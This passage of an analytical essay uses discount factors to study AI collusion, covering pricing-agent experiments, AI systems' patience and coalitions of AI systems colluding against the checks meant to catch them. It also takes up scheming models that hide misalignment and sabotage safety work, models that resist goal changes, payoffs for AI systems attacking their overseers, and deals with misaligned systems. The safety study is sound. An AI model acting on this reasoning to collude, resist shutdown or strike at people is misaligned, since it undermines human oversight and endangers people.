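Trigger strategies could produce this result, since a seller that cheats a permanent rival has more to lose, but they cannot explain it in half the runs. In those runs, the part of the program that set the price had no access to the rival's prices, so it could not punish a price cut. Staying together raised profits there too, from 0.23 to 0.53 on average, and the gap persisted to the end of training. When rivals had access to each other's prices, the gap at the end was smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

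Arslan and colleagues looked for punishment in settings where it was possible by forcing one seller to cut its price and recording the other's reaction. A seller may also lower its price after a rival's cut simply because that is the most profitable reply, not as a deterrent. This ordinary reaction accounted for a third to a half of what first looked like punishment. After subtracting it, the researchers could not tell whether lasting partnerships made punishment stronger.

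Prices may be high because permanent rivals learn from the same sequence of events. If one seller tries a high price, the other's profit rises immediately, whatever price it was charging. Both may then raise their estimates of what high prices earn, though neither is threatening or rewarding the other. Follow-up tests only partly supported this explanation.

A smaller set of experiments used language models that set prices without any training. Two Qwen2.5 models earned 0.38 and 0.55 more on the same scale with a permanent rival when the prompt left out the rival's price. Two models from other families showed no such effect.

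These findings make it harder to interpret any experiment that measures only prices. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, the sellers often mention avoiding price wars in their explanations, but the researchers never forced a price cut to see whether a price war would follow. The patient sellers may therefore have kept prices high because of the threat of a price war, or out of habit.

The difference affects how long such prices would last. In Arslan and colleagues' runs with hidden prices, permanent partners could have profited from a large price cut in about 80% of the situations tested, because the cut would have raised profit immediately and the other partner would not have responded. A seller that calculated its best price would have undercut its partner in those situations at any discount factor.

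## Whether a coalition of AI systems would hold

A firm's patience depends largely on what it pays for credit and how long it expects to survive. An AI system's patience could depend on how its developer trained it, how soon it expects shutdown or replacement, and whether it cares about what its successors achieve. Developers know some of the relevant numbers, but how much an AI system values the future is mostly conjecture.

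### Where an AI system's discount rate could come from

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding its actions, and developers usually choose a discount factor for later rewards. The patience this implies depends on how long each step lasts. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 69 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one. That is about a minute away if each step takes a second, but more than two months away if each takes a day.

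Anyone with the code of a Q-learning program can look up its discount factor, but a language model has no such setting. The pricing experiments tested only how models respond to a discount factor in a prompt. A model trained on hour-long tasks might care about nothing beyond the hour, or it might pursue longer-term goals across many tasks. If it cares only about the current task and knows when the task ends, its agreements may unravel from the last step backwards. A model also may not have a single discount factor. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, an essay on why people and AI systems might fail to reach deals, considers systems that seem to pursue different goals in different contexts or at different times.

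The chance of replacement matters most to a system that cares only about what happens while it is running. If that chance is h per period and the system has no other reason to discount, its discount factor is 1 − h. Records show how long developers have kept past models in service, but a system's discount factor depends on how long it expects to last, which is much harder to observe.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites evaluations in which models resisted attempts to change their goals, and work on models that appear aligned only during testing. This behaviour suggests that the models act to protect their goals and that later outcomes matter to them, but it does not show how much they discount those outcomes.

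A system that cares about its successors loses less when its operator replaces it. If each successor has a probability v of sharing its predecessor's goals, the system's effective discount factor is

1 − h(1 − v).

With a 30% chance of replacement, this is 0.70 if no successor shares the system's goals, 0.85 if half do and 1 if all do.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris (2025), gives arguments, but no measurements, for expecting a low v among misaligned systems, meaning systems with goals their developers did not intend. A system that cares mainly about itself gains nothing when its successor does well. If many different goals lead to good performance in training, two misaligned systems are unlikely to end up with the same ones. Developers could make shared goals even less likely by changing the training data between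 models.

### Two systems with different chances of replacement

Suppose system A expects a 30% chance of being replaced in each period and system B expects a 2% chance. Neither cares about its successors or discounts for any other reason, so their discount factors are 0.70 and 0.98. They share a prize worth 1 per period. Either can seize the whole prize once, after which neither gets anything. As in the cartel example, each needs a share of at least 1 minus its discount factor. A therefore needs 0.30 and B needs 0.02, so an equal split satisfies both.

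If A's chance of replacement rises to 60%, its discount factor falls to 0.40. Half the prize is then worth 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, to A, so it seizes the whole prize to get 1. A will stay only if it receives at least 0.6. B still does much better by accepting this split than by seizing the prize, because its remaining 0.4 is worth 20.

This assumes that A's successor takes A's place in the agreement and would keep punishing B for any earlier breach. If the agreement instead ends when either system is replaced, B faces A's risk too. The table shows the smallest shares that A and B would accept in each case.

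| | A's chance of replacement is 30% | A's chance of replacement is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Successors take over the agreement | 0.30 and 0.02 | 0.60 and 0.02 |
| Replacement ends the agreement | 0.31 and 0.31 | 0.61 and 0.61 |

In the bottom right case, no division works. B expects to last 50 periods on average, but it has little reason to cooperate with a partner that will probably be gone after the next period.

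If successors do take over, even a small chance that they share their predecessor's goals helps. At a 60% chance of replacement, A's discount factor returns to 0.70 if half of successors share those goals. An equal split requires a discount factor of only 0.5, which A reaches if one successor in six shares them.

### Why such a coalition might be fragile

Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could use many powerful AI systems safely without trusting any of them. Some would propose answers or plans, and others would look for errors and deception. One objection is that the systems might collude. Drexler replied that designers can choose the conditions under which the systems work, and the essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates this reply.

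| Conditions that help collusion | Conditions that disrupt it |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| Partial collusion is enough | A single defector can ruin it |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals |
| Free communication | Narrow channels |
| Repeated decisions that others can see | Single decisions that others can barely see |
| Everyone knows the situation | Systems lack shared knowledge of it |

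Drexler thinks ordinary engineering already favours the conditions on the right. For example, developers who want stable results may apply a fixed model to one problem after another without giving it any record of the earlier ones. Even with a discount factor of 0.99, such a model could not use a trigger strategy, because it would not know whether its partner had cheated.

If collusion requires every system to take part, an operator can break it by winning over just one. Suppose collusion gives each system 1 per period, and the operator offers a single reward for exposing it. With a discount factor of 0.98, continued silence is worth 50, so a smaller reward would not tempt the system. At 0.70, silence is worth 3.3, and at 0.40 only 1.7. The least patient system therefore needs the smallest reward, provided it expects to be paid promptly. Redwood Research lists collusion signals among what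 a misaligned system could disclose under a deal, and notes that paying one or a few systems may be enough.

Drexler's argument is strongest for systems that only answer questions and whose inputs people control. Agents that remember past work and cooperate for weeks are closer to the left-hand column. Large groups of agents built from one model are too, since they may have similar goals. Controls on communication can also fail, which may allow systems meant to be isolated to coordinate.

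Single decisions don't always prevent cooperation either, because programs that can read or accurately predict one another can cooperate in a game they play only once. To prevent this, designers would have to keep systems from knowing enough about each other, which is the condition in the last row of the table.

Selection could weaken a coalition even if no member decides to cheat. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argues that competition among companies and militaries will favour AI systems that pursue their own interests. If selfish systems are also copied more often, they could spread through a coalition like the defectors in the growth example, however patient the others are. But Hendrycks is mainly concerned with how AI systems will treat people. A group of systems that cooperated with one another at people's expense could also do well under the competition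 he describes.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) disputes the view that competition will produce cooperation by itself. It argues that selection favours cooperation only when partners meet repeatedly, can identify each other and can punish cheating, and when selection works quickly enough to prevent serious damage. AI systems often meet anonymously or through intermediaries. Their owners can also retrain them or run them through shell companies, which makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for past behaviour.

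These conditions are less of an obstacle to two sellers that compete every day. Trivedi and colleagues also cite pricing agents that reach high prices without being told to collude. These prices benefit the agents' owners and hurt only their customers, so competition between owners might not remove these agents.

### Why it might be firmer than a human coalition

Copies of one system that want the same outcome have no reason to cheat each other. But two copies may want different things even if their code is identical. If each wants as much reward as possible for itself, they are rivals, like two firms with identical costs.

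Such copies might still cooperate because they reason alike. If two identical programs receive identical inputs and neither chooses at random, they make the same choice. In the original prisoner's dilemma, they would then get 3 each if they cooperate or 1 each if they defect. This reason to cooperate weakens once the copies have different prompts or memories, as they would if they did different jobs.

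Commitments based on readable code last only as long as the code stays in use, and the developer usually decides how long that is. If A has a 60% chance of being replaced in each period, its program lasts about 1.7 periods on average, so it cannot credibly promise anything for the tenth period. The risk of replacement that makes A impatient also shortens its commitments, unless they bind its successor.

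Commitment can also make a coalition more dangerous. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond and colleagues identify collusion, conflict and failure to coordinate as the three main ways groups of AI systems can cause harm. They warn that systems able to make credible promises may also be able to make credible threats, and so extort concessions.

AI systems may have another advantage over human partners because they can respond faster. Trivedi and colleagues point out that an AI system can change its policy in days, while people and institutions need weeks, months or years. They do not discuss discount rates, but slow reactions raise the critical discount factor here as they do in cartels.

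Suppose an AI system shares a prize equally with a public agency that takes 90 days to respond to cheating. The system will cheat unless its daily discount factor is at least 0.9923. If it discounts the future only because it might be replaced, it must expect to last at least about 130 days. If its partner were another AI system that responded the next day, an expected life of two days would be enough. The same system could therefore cooperate reliably with other AI systems but not with people.

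Speed does not help a system to cooperate with successors that do not exist yet. Redwood Research considers whether an early misaligned system might help a later one take power in the hope of a reward. The two cannot agree on terms beforehand, and the early system would benefit only if the later one was misaligned, took power, and then thought it worthwhile to reward a predecessor that could no longer punish it. People can negotiate with the early system while it is still running, so Redwood Research thinks they are generally better placed to win its cooperation.

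### Whether trade would keep people and AI systems at peace

Salib and Goldstein argue that current law gives people and misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems a reason to attack each other. By AGI they mean systems that are at least as capable as people and can carry out long-term plans. Owners will want to shut down or retrain a system with the wrong goals, which gives the system a reason to stop them. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma. If one side attacks while the other does nothing, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other gets 0. Each side gets 1,000 if both attack and 3,000 if neither does. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack.

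A treaty not to attack would not help, because no court would be left to enforce it against the winner. Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. For example, a system could design a vaccine in return for computing power. Courts can enforce such small contracts, and in the model each trade gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking.

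The calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say in a note that discounting would generally just increase the number of rounds needed for trade to come out ahead, but that is true only for very patient parties. An endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), which reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. At 0.99, the series is worth 300, so trade never comes out ahead, however many rounds are added. For systems A and B, with discount factors of 0.70 and 0.98, the series is worth 10 and 150 respectively.

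The 0.9994 threshold is harder to meet when the parties trade less often. With one trade a day, a party with a yearly discount rate of up to about 24% would prefer trade to attack. With one trade a week, the limit is about 3%, and with one a year it is 0.06%. Salib and Goldstein stress that these payoffs are only illustrations, but for any payoffs, a party will prefer trade only if each trade is worth at least 1 − δ times what an attack would bring.

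The proposed rights could also make AI systems more patient, because a system that can sue anyone who deliberately destroys it may expect to last longer. If this cut A's chance of destruction from 30% to 0.05% per period, endless trade would be worth 6,000 to it, more than it could gain by attacking. Salib and Goldstein make the related point that a system that already expects shutdown has little to fear from further punishment, while one with property and contracts has something to lose.

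Even then, each side must trust the other not to attack first. If endless trade is worth 6,000, a side that is less than 50% sure the other will cooperate does better by attacking. At a discount factor of 0.9998, trade is worth 15,000 and the required confidence falls to about 9%. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest granting rights early, while people could still control the systems without them. People would be sacrificing some of that control, which would make the grant a credible sign that they meant to cooperate.

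### What happens as AI systems become more powerful

The argument also has to hold when the balance of power changes. Salib and Goldstein accept that people who expect AI systems to overtake them have a reason to strike first. This makes a bare promise not to shut systems down hard to believe. They argue that trade avoids the problem because it creates value that a conflict would destroy.

The value that trade would have to create to keep the peace depends on people's patience, since they are the declining side. In the earlier model of unequal growth, suppose the share people could secure by fighting falls from 50% to 10% within one period. With a discount factor of 0.9, they are certain to strike if striking would destroy less than about 24% of all present and future value, counting lost trade. They never strike if it would destroy more than about 76%. In between, the outcome depends on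 how generously the AI systems would share the gains from peace once they were stronger. If people's discount factor were 0.5, they would have no reason to strike.

Trade makes peace more likely, but a promise to stay generous is still hard to make credible. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war destroys 20% of resources, which would be too little to prevent a first strike if there were no trade to lose.

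Salib and Goldstein expect AI systems to benefit from trade with people for a long time. Even a system that is better than people at everything may gain by leaving some tasks to them and using its time and computing power for more valuable ones. Trade no longer benefits the system if people can't do anything useful for it, or if they need energy that it would rather use itself. If it could also defeat people while losing almost nothing, it would have no reason to keep the peace.

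To delay that point, Salib and Goldstein propose legal duties in return for rights. The law could forbid AI systems to improve their own capabilities without human oversight, or to buy weapons and political influence. People could also invest in defences, including a shutdown system that works only some of the time. The duties rely on future penalties, so they would have less effect on a system that expected to be replaced before a court could act. The defences would deter even an impatient system if they made an attack likely to fail immediately.

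### Paying misaligned systems to cooperate

Redwood Research proposes deals with weaker AI systems that have no good alternative. It calls these systems early schemers, meaning misaligned systems that work strategically against their overseers but have no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future. People would offer such an AI money, held by a foundation that represents the AI's interests. In return, the AI would reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research and report security flaws.

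Most of the money would stay in escrow until people could check whether the system had kept its side of the deal. That might take years and much better tools for inspecting AI systems. Redwood Research acknowledges that delayed payment does not work for a system with a high discount rate. The foundation's promise to pay 100 after ten periods is worth 82 today at a discount factor of 0.98, but only 2.8 at 0.70 and about 0.01 at 0.40.

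A high chance of replacement does not always make a system this impatient. A system that wants better lives for animals may want them whether or not it is still running, and the foundation could keep spending money for that purpose after the system is replaced. Replacement would end the system's influence, so it has good reason to accept a deal soon. A system that cares only about its own experience or reward while it runs would find the same offer almost worthless.

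People could pay the second kind of system at once, and it might accept very little. At a discount factor of 0.70, a payment of 3 now is worth more than 100 in ten periods. But people would then have nothing left to withhold if the system kept sabotaging their work. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore recommends considering deals that both sides can complete and check in the near term. Such a deal could cover evidence of misalignment, but not a promise to refrain from attempting a takeover, because people may be unable to verify that promise until much later.

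The system has its own reasons to doubt the offer. It cannot legally own property, and its developer may be able to train it to believe in a deal that does not exist. If a system with a discount factor of 0.98 sees only a 25% chance of receiving the 100, the offer is worth about 20 to it instead of 82. Negotiating is also risky, because a system that shows interest may reveal that it is misaligned and be retrained without payment. The essay suggests telling aligned systems to negotiate as if they were misaligned, so that showing interest would not reveal misalignment.

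Fast progress in AI could leave little time for such deals. While developers can fully control a system, they may see no reason to pay it. The next version may be so capable that no credible offer, even $100 billion, is enough. The essay treats this as a possible obstacle, not a forecast. This obstacle would affect patient and impatient systems alike, because a system with a good chance of taking over soon does not have to wait long for the benefits.
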